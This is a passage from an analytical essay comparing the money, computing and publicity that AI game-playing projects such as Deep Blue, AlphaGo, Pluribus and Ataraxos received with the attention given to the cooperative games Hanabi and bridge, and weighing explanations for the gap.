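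GIB and Ben differed most as declarers, and the gap depended on the type of contract. With a trump suit, GIB averaged 55.93 percent and Ben 48.41. Without one, GIB averaged 50.87 and Ben 49.21, and they did about equally well in three no trumps. Most of GIB's advantage would therefore not have appeared in a contest played only in three no trumps, like the one in Paris. NooK's lead over the champions might likewise have been larger or smaller in other contracts.

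Recent events that combine people and robots don't test the robots against experts either. Bridge Base Online and Funbridge advertised their eBridge Cup, held from September to November 2025 with a $15,000 prize fund, as a challenge between humans and artificial intelligence. Each person played with an AI partner against two AI opponents, but competed for the prizes against other people. Similarly, in Bridge Base Online's *ACBL Challenge* (2026), two people play the same deal, each with and against robots, and the one with the better result wins.

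People who play with these robots still have trouble knowing what a bid means. In May 2025, a player complained in the *Ben on BBO* thread about a double that should have shown two suits. The robot had four cards in one of them and only two in the other. The player misplayed the hand because they had counted on the robot holding four hearts.

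## How much money and publicity each game received

Spending, research activity and publicity need separate comparisons, because a program that costs very little can still make headlines, and researchers can write many papers about a game without the public hearing of it.

The table compares Hanabi and bridge with six well-known projects. Deep Blue was IBM's chess computer. AlphaStar was DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Pluribus played six-player poker. Cicero, from Meta, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often break alliances. The Hanabi row covers the 2019 proposal and its largest training run. GPUs are graphics processors, TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and a petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Empty cells mean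 there is no reliable figure.

| Project | Sponsor | Authors of main paper | Computing | Public match or prize | Audience | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deep Blue**, 1997 | IBM | 3 | 480 custom chess chips | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov; $700,000 for the winner | | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| **AlphaGo**, 2016 | Google DeepMind | 20 | 50 GPUs for about four weeks | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional; $1 million for the winner | Over 200 million, by DeepMind's count | *Nature* |
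| **AlphaStar**, 2019 | DeepMind | 42 | 32 TPUs for 44 days per agent | Games against professionals, shown online | | *Nature* |
| **OpenAI Five**, 2019 | OpenAI | | About 770 petaflop/s-days | Beat the Dota 2 world champions | | None |
| **Pluribus**, 2019 | Facebook and Carnegie Mellon | 2 | 12,400 processor-core hours | 10,000 hands against professionals, who shared $50,000 | | *Science* |
| **Cicero**, 2022 | Meta | | | 40 anonymous online games | | *Science* |
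| **Hanabi**, 2019 | DeepMind and Google Brain | 15 | About 100 CPU-years | None | | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| **NooK**, 2022 | NukkAI | | | Two-day challenge with eight bridge champions | | |

The number of authors on a paper is only a rough guide to team size. Deep Blue's main paper has three authors, but more than three people worked on the machine.

### Matches, prizes and audiences

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each faced a famous player on an announced date for a large prize. The press still mentioned the chess match more than 20 years later, when Scientific American opened a story about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with Deep Blue's opponent, Garry Kasparov, walking off the stage.

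AlphaGo is the only project in the table with a widely quoted audience figure, which comes from its sponsor and probably includes many people who saw only part of a broadcast. The figure is enough to show that the match was a very large public event, but it can't be used to rank the other projects.

Two of the famous projects, OpenAI Five and Cicero, did involve cooperation. OpenAI Five controlled all five players on its side, and Cicero had to win allies. Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022) covered Meta's Cicero together with a DeepMind program for Stratego, and described the games as involving deception, negotiation and cooperation. But OpenAI Five and Cicero both had opponents, so journalists could still report a win over people.

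Hanabi has had no comparable event. The people who played with its agents were mostly volunteers in experiments.

Bridge has had more publicity than Hanabi. Around 1990, Zia Mahmood offered £1 million, which nobody ever collected. The offer was larger than the prize in the AlphaGo match, even without adjusting for inflation. NooK's contest in Paris also made international headlines.

### Spending on computing

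The computing figures in the table are hard to compare. Deep Blue's figure is for the chips that chose moves during the match, while most of the others are for training. AlphaStar's figure is for a single agent, although DeepMind trained several. None of the figures includes salaries or failed experiments, which may have cost more than the final run.

Pluribus and the Hanabi baseline both ran on ordinary processors, so their computing costs can be roughly compared. One training run of ACHA, with 30 linked agents, used a hundred years of processor time on Hanabi. That is 876,000 hours, about 70 times the 12,400 hours Pluribus needed to compute its basic strategy. At five cents per processor-hour, the Hanabi run would have cost about $44,000. Pluribus's developers put their own cost at roughly $150.

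Bard and colleagues warn that the estimate of 100 CPU-years is probably too high, because the run didn't keep its processors fully busy and other jobs on the same machines could interrupt it. Even a tenth of that would be more processor time than Pluribus used. The run's agents still scored below handwritten programs, whereas Pluribus beat professionals and appeared in *Science*.

The other Hanabi baseline, Rainbow, was much cheaper to train, taking about seven days on a single GPU. Hanabi's simulator is also very fast, so a small group can do useful research on the game without a large budget.

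For bridge, spending is mostly unknown, and NukkAI's comparison of NooK with AlphaGo doesn't give an amount that could fill the empty cell.

### Hanabi and bridge at the large laboratories

Two of the richest AI laboratories proposed Hanabi as a benchmark, and Facebook's AI group developed SPARTA, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning within about two years. DeepMind and Facebook researchers also trained networks to bid at bridge.

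Some of these researchers had also worked on the famous games. Nolan Bard, Neil Burch and Michael Bowling helped write both the Hanabi proposal and the *Science* paper on DeepStack, an earlier poker program. Marc Lanctot helped write the Hanabi proposal and the 2016 AlphaGo paper. Burch also worked on DeepMind's bridge bidding and on its Stratego program. The laboratories therefore had people working on Hanabi and bridge who knew how to build a record-breaking game program.

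As far as the public record shows, the laboratories gave neither game a project on the scale of AlphaStar, which had dozens of authors and played a series of matches against professionals. Facebook's Hanabi papers typically had a handful of authors and reported scores in simulated games.

Research activity is harder to measure than the number of authors. Citation counts would give some idea of it, but they would tend to exaggerate how much research the most famous programs led to. A paper can cite AlphaGo as an example of progress without using any of its methods, while a paper that cites the Hanabi proposal is more likely to have used the game. Counts of papers that test an agent in each game would be better, although they would still be higher for games with free, fast software.

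Hanabi has done well within its own specialty. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about Stratego, calls Hanabi the most popular benchmark among fully cooperative games with hidden information.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, shows how much cheaper record-breaking game programs have become. The same people used the same techniques for Stratego and Hanabi, which also allows an unusually direct comparison of the publicity each game received.

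In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Like chess, Stratego is a zero-sum game.

DeepMind had already spent heavily on Stratego. A 2022 paper in *Science* with 34 authors described its program, DeepNash. Google DeepMind (2022) presented the work as a step towards AI for situations with limited information about other people. The Decoder reported that DeepNash reliably beat human professionals, based on 42 wins in 50 online games. But Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the website hosting those games by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world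 titles.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Niemeijer over three weeks, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, which comes to $1,300.

Training the final version took 16 GPUs for a week and another four GPUs for four days, or 3,072 GPU-hours. The researchers put the cost at less than $8,000. They estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices, about 400 to 600 times as much. That estimate relies on one DeepNash researcher's memory of how long the training took, and neither figure covers staff or earlier experiments. The gap is far too large to be explained by these limitations.

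The savings came partly from a fast simulator, but Ataraxos also needed about 34 times fewer practice games than DeepNash. Hidden information tends to make self-play cycle between strategies. If a program bluffs more, its copy learns to expect bluffs, which makes bluffing less effective, and so on. Ataraxos makes large changes early in training, with a strong pull towards random play to keep it from settling on one style too soon. It gradually reduces both the size of the changes and the pull.

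Before each move, a second network suggests what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. Ataraxos samples some of these possibilities and plays out each candidate move to estimate its value. It then changes its move probabilities as if it were doing one more step of training:

new probability ∝ π^(a/(a+b)) × ρ^(b/(a+b)) × exp(value/(a+b))

Here π is the probability the main network gives the move, and ρ is the probability a random player would give it. The numbers a and b, which were 0.02 and 0.002 in the match, set how closely the program sticks to each. If the network and the random player both give two moves equal probability, and the search values one of them 0.01 higher, that move's probability rises from 50 to about 61 percent. With a difference of 0.05, it rises to about 91 percent.

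Ataraxos scored about 2095 without search and 2218 with it, on a rating scale like the one used in chess. When the researchers set a to zero, so that the search no longer had to stay close to the network, the rating fell to 1733 because the search learned to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share.

The same approach works in Hanabi, where the second network predicts the player's own hidden cards. Every player can search, and scores rose as more players searched. This table gives average scores over 10,000 games with everyone searching. The last column gives the best earlier results for the handwritten hat code, also with search.

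| Players | Ataraxos | Perfect games | WTFWThat with SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 24.65 | 77.5% | |
| **3** | 24.86 | 89.9% | 24.83 |
| **4** | 24.85 | 88.4% | 24.96 |
| **5** | 24.41 | 58.1% | 24.94 |

Sokota and colleagues describe these results as a new state of the art at every team size, which is true among learned agents. The hat code still scores higher than Ataraxos with four and five players, and with five it does so even without using search. The two-player result took about a hundredth of the computing used for the previous record. As with earlier records, all the players on a team were copies of the same program.

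The researchers also tested Ataraxos on dou dizhu, a Chinese card game with millions of players, and it beat the best existing programs. Like bridge, dou dizhu has both partners and opponents, with two "peasants" cooperating against a "landlord".

The final paper appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, according to MIT's announcement, Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026). Hanabi therefore reached one of the two most prominent science journals, but as a supporting example. The news stories also led with Stratego. The headline of ABC Color's *Un modelo de IA se impone a los mejores jugadores* (2026), a Spanish news agency story carried in Paraguay, is about beating the best players of a popular strategy game. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) mentions Hanabi once, in the last paragraph.

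This isn't a perfectly fair test of the two games' appeal, because the Stratego program beat a champion for the first time, while the Hanabi program improved scores that were already close to the maximum. But Stratego wasn't especially famous either. One reader commented under Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) that they hadn't seen the game mentioned in about 40 years.

The publicity didn't depend on a rich sponsor either. The researchers worked at four American universities and had grants from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and others. Gabriele Farina, the senior researcher, told a reporter that academics don't have access to huge numbers of GPUs.

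### Games in public benchmarks since 2025

Companies now also use games to compare general language models. In 2025, Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where models play each other in public, starting with chess. Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, named Go and poker as the next classic games.

The next two games were poker and Werewolf, added in February 2026. In Werewolf, a team of villagers tries to identify the werewolves among them by talking and voting. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, calls it the platform's first team-based game and says that it tests skills AI agents need to collaborate with people and with each other. Google thus wanted to measure collaboration, but chose a game in which some players are secretly enemies. Neither Hanabi nor bridge was among the platform's three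 games at that point.

Google also publicized the expansion with three days of livestreams featuring commentary from the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and three well-known poker players.

The research group Epoch AI did choose a cooperative card game, Earthborne Rangers, for a benchmark it launched in July 2026. People can play it as a team exploring a wilderness, but Epoch's test has one player per game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the test was meant to show whether models learn from experience. The game suited this purpose because it was obscure, used mostly text and took a long time to master.

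A later option lets a model direct up to four helpers, which Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes as playing separate games at the same time. The helpers can explore different strategies and report back, but they never have to coordinate as partners in one game. Scores on this benchmark are therefore no evidence about teamwork, even though the best models now score higher than the median human.

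Epoch also paid for a human comparison, which Hanabi researchers have found hard to get. It recruited 15 people at $30 an hour for up to 60 hours each, plus bonuses for high scores. At that rate, measuring an average Hanabi score to within a point would cost about $3,600, for about 60 two-hour sessions that each pair one person with one program.

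## Explanations for the lower prestige of cooperative card games

Most explanations for the lower prestige of Hanabi and bridge are inferences from comparing them with more famous games. Two first-hand accounts describe how a laboratory chose a game, one about Dota 2 and one about Diplomacy.

### How OpenAI and Facebook chose their games

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described the choice of Dota 2 in an interview, Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). The team wanted a game hard enough to push its algorithms to their limits, but had no particular one in mind. They worked down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a website where people watch others play video games. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on the Linux operating system and had no interface for outside programs. Dota 2 was the first game on the list that met both requirements. Its fans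 had also worked out how to read recordings of matches, and about 1.5 million recordings were available to download. Brockman added that a game makes a good target because success is "very binary testable."

By these standards, Hanabi's main weakness would have been its small audience. Hanabi has had fast, free software since 2019, and players have recorded many thousands of games online. Bridge is less convenient. Rong and colleagues, for example, had to operate WBridge5 by hand. But neither card game was likely to come up in a search that started with the most-watched video games.

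Noam Brown, who worked on both Pluribus and SPARTA, explained the choice of Diplomacy on the podcast No Priors. In 2019, AI researchers were discussing the next benchmark, and suggestions included Hanabi, Werewolf and Settlers of Catan, a board game about trading and building. But programs had just beaten leading players at StarCraft II and Dota 2, and OpenAI had released GPT-2, an early language model that greatly impressed Brown. He thought a team of five could master Catan in a year. He and his colleagues looked for the hardest game they could think of, and chose Diplomacy because a program that negotiated with people in ordinary language still seemed like science fiction.

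Brown didn't say why they passed over Hanabi, but it may also have looked too easy. In December 2019, ten months after Bard and colleagues proposed the game as a challenge, Facebook AI (2019) announced that its bot had exceeded elite human performance. Playing well with strangers was still unsolved, but harder to describe as a single goal.

Neither Brockman nor Brown called cooperation a drawback. Brown saw it as one of Diplomacy's attractions, because useful AI systems will have to work with people. Both men were looking back on successful projects, though, so their accounts may simplify the original discussions.

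### What the famous games have in common

If some feature of Hanabi and bridge deterred laboratories, most of the games that drew large projects should lack it. This table compares the games on three features.

| Game | Hidden information | Partners | Opponents | Well-known program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | No | No | Yes | Deep Blue |
| **Go** | No | No | Yes | AlphaGo |
| **Six-player poker** | Yes | No | Yes | Pluribus |
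| **StarCraft II** | Yes | No | Yes | AlphaStar |
| **Dota 2** | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI Five |
| **Diplomacy** | Yes, private talks | Temporary allies | Yes | Cicero |
| **Bridge** | Yes | Yes | Yes | NooK |
| **Hanabi** | Yes | Yes | No | SPARTA |

Hidden information clearly didn't deter researchers. Brown said it made poker attractive after AlphaGo's success, because nobody knew whether programs could handle it against top players. Having partners didn't rule a game out either, since OpenAI spent heavily on Dota 2, a team game.

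Bridge has the same entries as Dota 2 in all three columns, so these features cannot explain why bridge received less investment. Hanabi is the only game in the table without opponents.

### Public matches and champions

Baumann (2022) suggests in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that one possible reason research has concentrated on zero-sum games is that a contest with a winner and a loser makes a better story than a team's average score.

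Chess shows how useful such contests were to AI researchers. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the weakness of chess programs in a 1965 critique of AI. Researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and a program called MacHack, which won easily. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and the result had no bearing on his broader argument, but the researchers publicized it widely. The Fredkin Prize, created in 1980, offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion.

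Hanabi could have public matches too. A pair of experts and a pair of programs could play the same shuffles in separate rooms, much as bridge teams do, and the pair with the higher total would win. But the match might be dull. SPARTA gets a perfect score of 25 in 75.5 percent of two-player games, and experienced players guessed that top human pairs might do so in 60 to 70 percent. If so, the pairs would tie at 25 on about half the shuffles or more. If the human rate were 65 percent, each pair would need to play about 300 games for an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference. At 20 minutes a game, this would take the human pair 100 hours.

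Poker has a similar problem with luck, but organizers overcame it with long matches and prize money. In one contest, a program by Brown's group lost to professionals over 80,000 hands. In January 2017, the group played another match against four top professionals for $200,000. Deep Blue's 1997 match had only six games, which Ensmenger notes were too few to give the machine a chess rating. A match with a winner can therefore be a great public event even if it doesn't measure skill precisely.

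Facebook based its claim about elite human performance in Hanabi on the judgement of experienced players who had evaluated the bot. This is much less dramatic than defeating a champion, and it is weaker evidence.

The lack of a champion to beat is a plausible reason for Hanabi's low profile, but this is an inference, since the people choosing the games have not said this about Hanabi. It doesn't explain bridge's low profile, because bridge has had world champions for decades. Even Zia Mahmood's £1 million offer is not known to have attracted a large laboratory.

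### Guarantees from self-play

Bard and colleagues stressed that self-play offers no guarantee in Hanabi like the one it can provide in two-player zero-sum games. Meta AI drew the same contrast when it introduced Cicero, saying that self-play had been enough for chess, Go and poker, but that in games that involve cooperation with people, a program has to model what people will actually do.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, suggest that the mathematical convenience of two-player zero-sum games may explain why researchers have given them so much attention. If such a game is written out as a table, Row's best plan is the solution of a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently:

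maximize v, subject to Σᵢ xᵢ A(i, j) ≥ v for every column j

Here A(i, j) is what Column pays Row when they choose row i and column j, and xᵢ is the probability that Row chooses row i. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. The solution v is the most Row can guarantee on average, whatever Column does. In the small example in the first section, v is 0, and Row never chooses row C. Finding the best joint strategy for a team with hidden information is much harder in general.

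This convenience matters less in practice because a complete table for chess would need a row for every possible plan for the whole game, so nobody can solve chess this way. Programs for large games rely on approximations, and the guarantee applies only to the extent that these come close to an equilibrium.

The famous projects also included games without the guarantee, so its absence evidently didn't stop a laboratory from investing in a game. Pluribus played against five opponents and Cicero against six, so the two-player theorem applied to neither. Brown's group chose Diplomacy knowing that it would require new methods.

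The guarantee has more to do with how convincing the results are. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had no part in its training, but SPARTA's record came only from teams whose members shared a strategy. To make an equally general claim about Hanabi, researchers would have needed a widely accepted set of partners, which didn't exist in 2019.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

In the mid-1960s, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought Kronrod may have been answering physicists who complained about the computer time he spent on chess (*The Fruitfly on the Fly*, 1989). McCarthy defended the comparison by imagining a critic who tells the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to study elephants because they are more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have replied that fruit flies produce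 a new generation in two weeks, that thousands fit in a bottle and that they are cheap to feed.

Chess has clear rules and a definite result, but so do checkers and Go. Ensmenger argues that chess won out because of the culture that had grown up around it:

- Chess was well known in the West and had a reputation as a test of intelligence. Few people outside Asia played Go.
- Many programmers already played chess, including the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. Employers even looked for chess players when they hired programmers.
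- Written notation gave researchers a large stock of past games, standard openings and puzzles to use as data and tests.
- Tournaments and numerical ratings allowed them to show steady progress.
- People who played by post were used to opponents they couldn't see.

A related explanation from the Computer History Museum is that the founders of AI followed a philosophical tradition that valued logic above emotional and social skills. Someone with those values would favour chess over a game about understanding one's partner.

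By the time of the first computer championship in 1997, bridge had many of the same advantages, including written records, tournaments, a world federation and a reputation for difficulty. But it lacked an algorithm as convenient as minimax, the standard method in chess. A minimax program looks a few moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and assumes that each side will choose its best move. The method was easy to program and tolerated mistakes in the code. One early minimax program, Microchess, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Above all, a faster computer made the program stronger. Ensmenger points out that this steady progress was particularly valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report contributed to cuts in AI funding.

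Hidden cards prevent bridge programs from using minimax as simply as chess programs do. GIB's double-dummy analysis came much later and covered only part of the game. Bridge programs also lacked agreements about what bids mean, which faster computers didn't supply. These obstacles probably explain the early difference between chess and bridge better than prestige alone, although Ensmenger doesn't discuss bridge.

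Cultural standing also helps explain why Go became famous in AI, even though its programs had long been weak. In 1989, McCarthy estimated that the best Go programs were about twenty levels behind the world champion, compared with three in chess. This weakness helped make AlphaGo's success impressive. StarCraft II and Dota 2 had no comparable history as symbols of intelligence, but they had large audiences and professional players. Hanabi had neither that history nor that following. Digital Trends (2019) added "If you're confused, you're not alone" when it told readers that Hanabi was the next challenge for AI.

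Computer chess was famous, but it wasn't a particularly productive field of research. McCarthy complained in 1989 that most people in the field were "sportsmen and businessmen" with little reason to publish how their programs worked. After Deep Blue's victory, he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if researchers had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." Ensmenger agrees that computer chess produced little fundamental theory, and notes that IBM dismantled Deep Blue immediately after the match.

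Hanabi has arguably served mainly as a research tool. Bellemare called it a "Petri dish" for studying how algorithms learn to cooperate, and researchers have used it to develop general methods such as Off-Belief Learning.

### Obstacles specific to bridge

A laboratory might have considered bridge's bidding agreements, disclosure rules and four players too much trouble for a game with a fairly small market. This is almost entirely inference, because nobody who helped choose the famous games is on record as rejecting bridge for these reasons.

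The number of seats a program had to fill is unlikely to have mattered much. OpenAI's program played all five members of a Dota 2 team, and bridge programs have entered championships in teams of four identical copies. The requirement to explain bids to opponents is a more serious obstacle for a network that invents its own bidding system. But researchers can start from an existing system, as Lockhart and colleagues did, or play an unofficial match under agreed rules. NukkAI removed the auction from its match and still attracted eight champions and international coverage.

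Market size is hard to judge without figures for bridge. Dota 2 was a very large business. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) put the prize pool of that year's main tournament at more than $35 million. But the game's popularity mattered more as a source of recordings, strong opponents and public interest than as a market, because OpenAI was not trying to sell a better Dota program.

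Difficulty doesn't seem to have kept researchers away, since it had helped attract Brown to Diplomacy. But when Brown called bridge an unsolved challenge in 2022, he added, according to Vanian, "I'm not working on it," without giving a reason.

### Opportunities to display computing power

Researchers can study Hanabi with little computing power. Bellemare reported that an agent could learn to average 15 points after about 16 hours of training on one GPU. A laboratory that wanted to show what it could do with thousands of processors might have preferred a more demanding game.

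OpenAI presented its Dota 2 project partly as a demonstration of scale. Its paper describes the key ingredient as scaling existing learning methods to "unprecedented levels," using thousands of GPUs over several months. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, told Y Combinator that new machine-learning ideas had taken perhaps a few person-weeks and that nearly all the daily work was engineering.

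Quartz's *Why are AI researchers so obsessed with games?* reported in 2018 that OpenAI's robotics team had used the same game-playing code to train a mechanical hand. Within a couple of weeks, it matched what the team had been trying to build for months.

But Hanabi's lower prestige can't be mainly due to how little computing it takes to simulate. Go and chess are also easy to simulate, and laboratories still used large amounts of computing on them. Hanabi research can use a lot too, since ACHA was trained for 20 billion steps. Pluribus became famous even though computing its basic strategy cost only about $150. No one in the two first-hand accounts gives ease of simulation as a reason to reject a game, although Brockman and his colleagues clearly wanted one that would test the limits of their methods.

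### The move to language models

Bard and colleagues' proposal came out around the time language models were beginning to attract more attention. Some researchers were already thinking beyond games. Jonas Schneider of OpenAI told Quartz in 2018 that he hoped Dota 2 would be "kind of the last video game milestone."

Brown's account partly supports this explanation, because GPT-2 was one of the advances that led him to look for a more ambitious goal. Diplomacy also lets a program use language in a way that Hanabi and bridge don't. So in 2019, a laboratory with a promising language model had more reason to try Diplomacy than either card game.

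If the timing had been the main problem, competitive games should have lost attention along with cooperative ones, but some did not. DeepMind published its Stratego program in 2022, and Google chose chess to open its Game Arena for language models in 2025. The timing also can't explain why bridge had received relatively little investment before 2019. It may help explain why no laboratory followed SPARTA with a Hanabi project on the scale of AlphaStar, but a count of new projects in each game by year would be better evidence.

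### Research on conflict and common interest

Dafoe and colleagues argued that machine learning had focused too heavily on zero-sum games. To support this, they analysed which papers researchers cited, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems into those about conflicting interests, mixed motives and common interest.

| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations that went to work on conflicting interests |
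|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | About 10–15% |
| Economics | 2% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |

The difference is large, but Dafoe and colleagues called their keywords a rough proxy. Papers about Dota 2 are hard to classify because the game combines conflict between teams with common interest within each team. Citations to a famous program may also reflect its publicity, so they can't show whether researchers' interests caused the publicity or followed it.

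Even if the pattern is accurate, saying that "researchers favoured conflict" mostly restates it without explaining why they did. Dafoe and colleagues point to mathematical convenience, while Baumann adds drama, easier benchmarking and what researchers call a natural curriculum. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so its task gets harder as it improves, whereas a Hanabi program's task gets easier when its partner improves.

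These reasons also suggest that the choices were sensible. A win over a strong opponent is easy to recognize, and researchers can use ratings to tell whether a program is improving before it can beat the best players. OpenAI kept its Dota program's rating on the office wall and updated it as researchers tried new ideas. Methods developed for competitive games could also be useful elsewhere. Dafoe and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimization, a method from poker research that later improved programs for games with mixed motives.

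Hanabi's score is easier to calculate than a chess rating, but it is hard to judge an agent's skill from it because the score depends on the partner and there is no good human baseline. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a stronger explanation for ad hoc teamwork than for self-play, where researchers could compare programs on the same scale. It explains little for bridge, where IMPs provide a standard measure between opposing teams.

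What was convenient to study also differed from what most needed studying. Facebook AI and Lerer et al. both presented Hanabi as a way to work on coordination, which programs would need outside games. Dafoe et al. reported in 2020 that multi-agent reinforcement learning already seemed to be moving towards common-interest games such as Hanabi and Overcooked.

Critics of zero-sum games were often more interested in mixed-motive settings, where people have both shared and conflicting goals, and didn't necessarily want Hanabi to become the new flagship benchmark. Baumann calls full cooperation a particularly easy case because it leaves out bargaining, mistrust and broken promises.

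To illustrate how common mixed motives are, Dafoe and colleagues use the simplest two-player games, in which each player has two choices and ranks the four possible outcomes without ties. The two rankings can be combined in 24 × 24 ways. Swapping the names of either player's choices doesn't create a new game, so dividing by four leaves 144 games. The players have opposite rankings in six of these, identical rankings in another six, and mixed motives in the remaining 132. By this count, pure common interest is as unusual as pure conflict, though the count doesn't measure how often each kind of situation occurs in life. Diplomacy fits the critics' priorities better than Hanabi does, because its players need allies but can also betray them.
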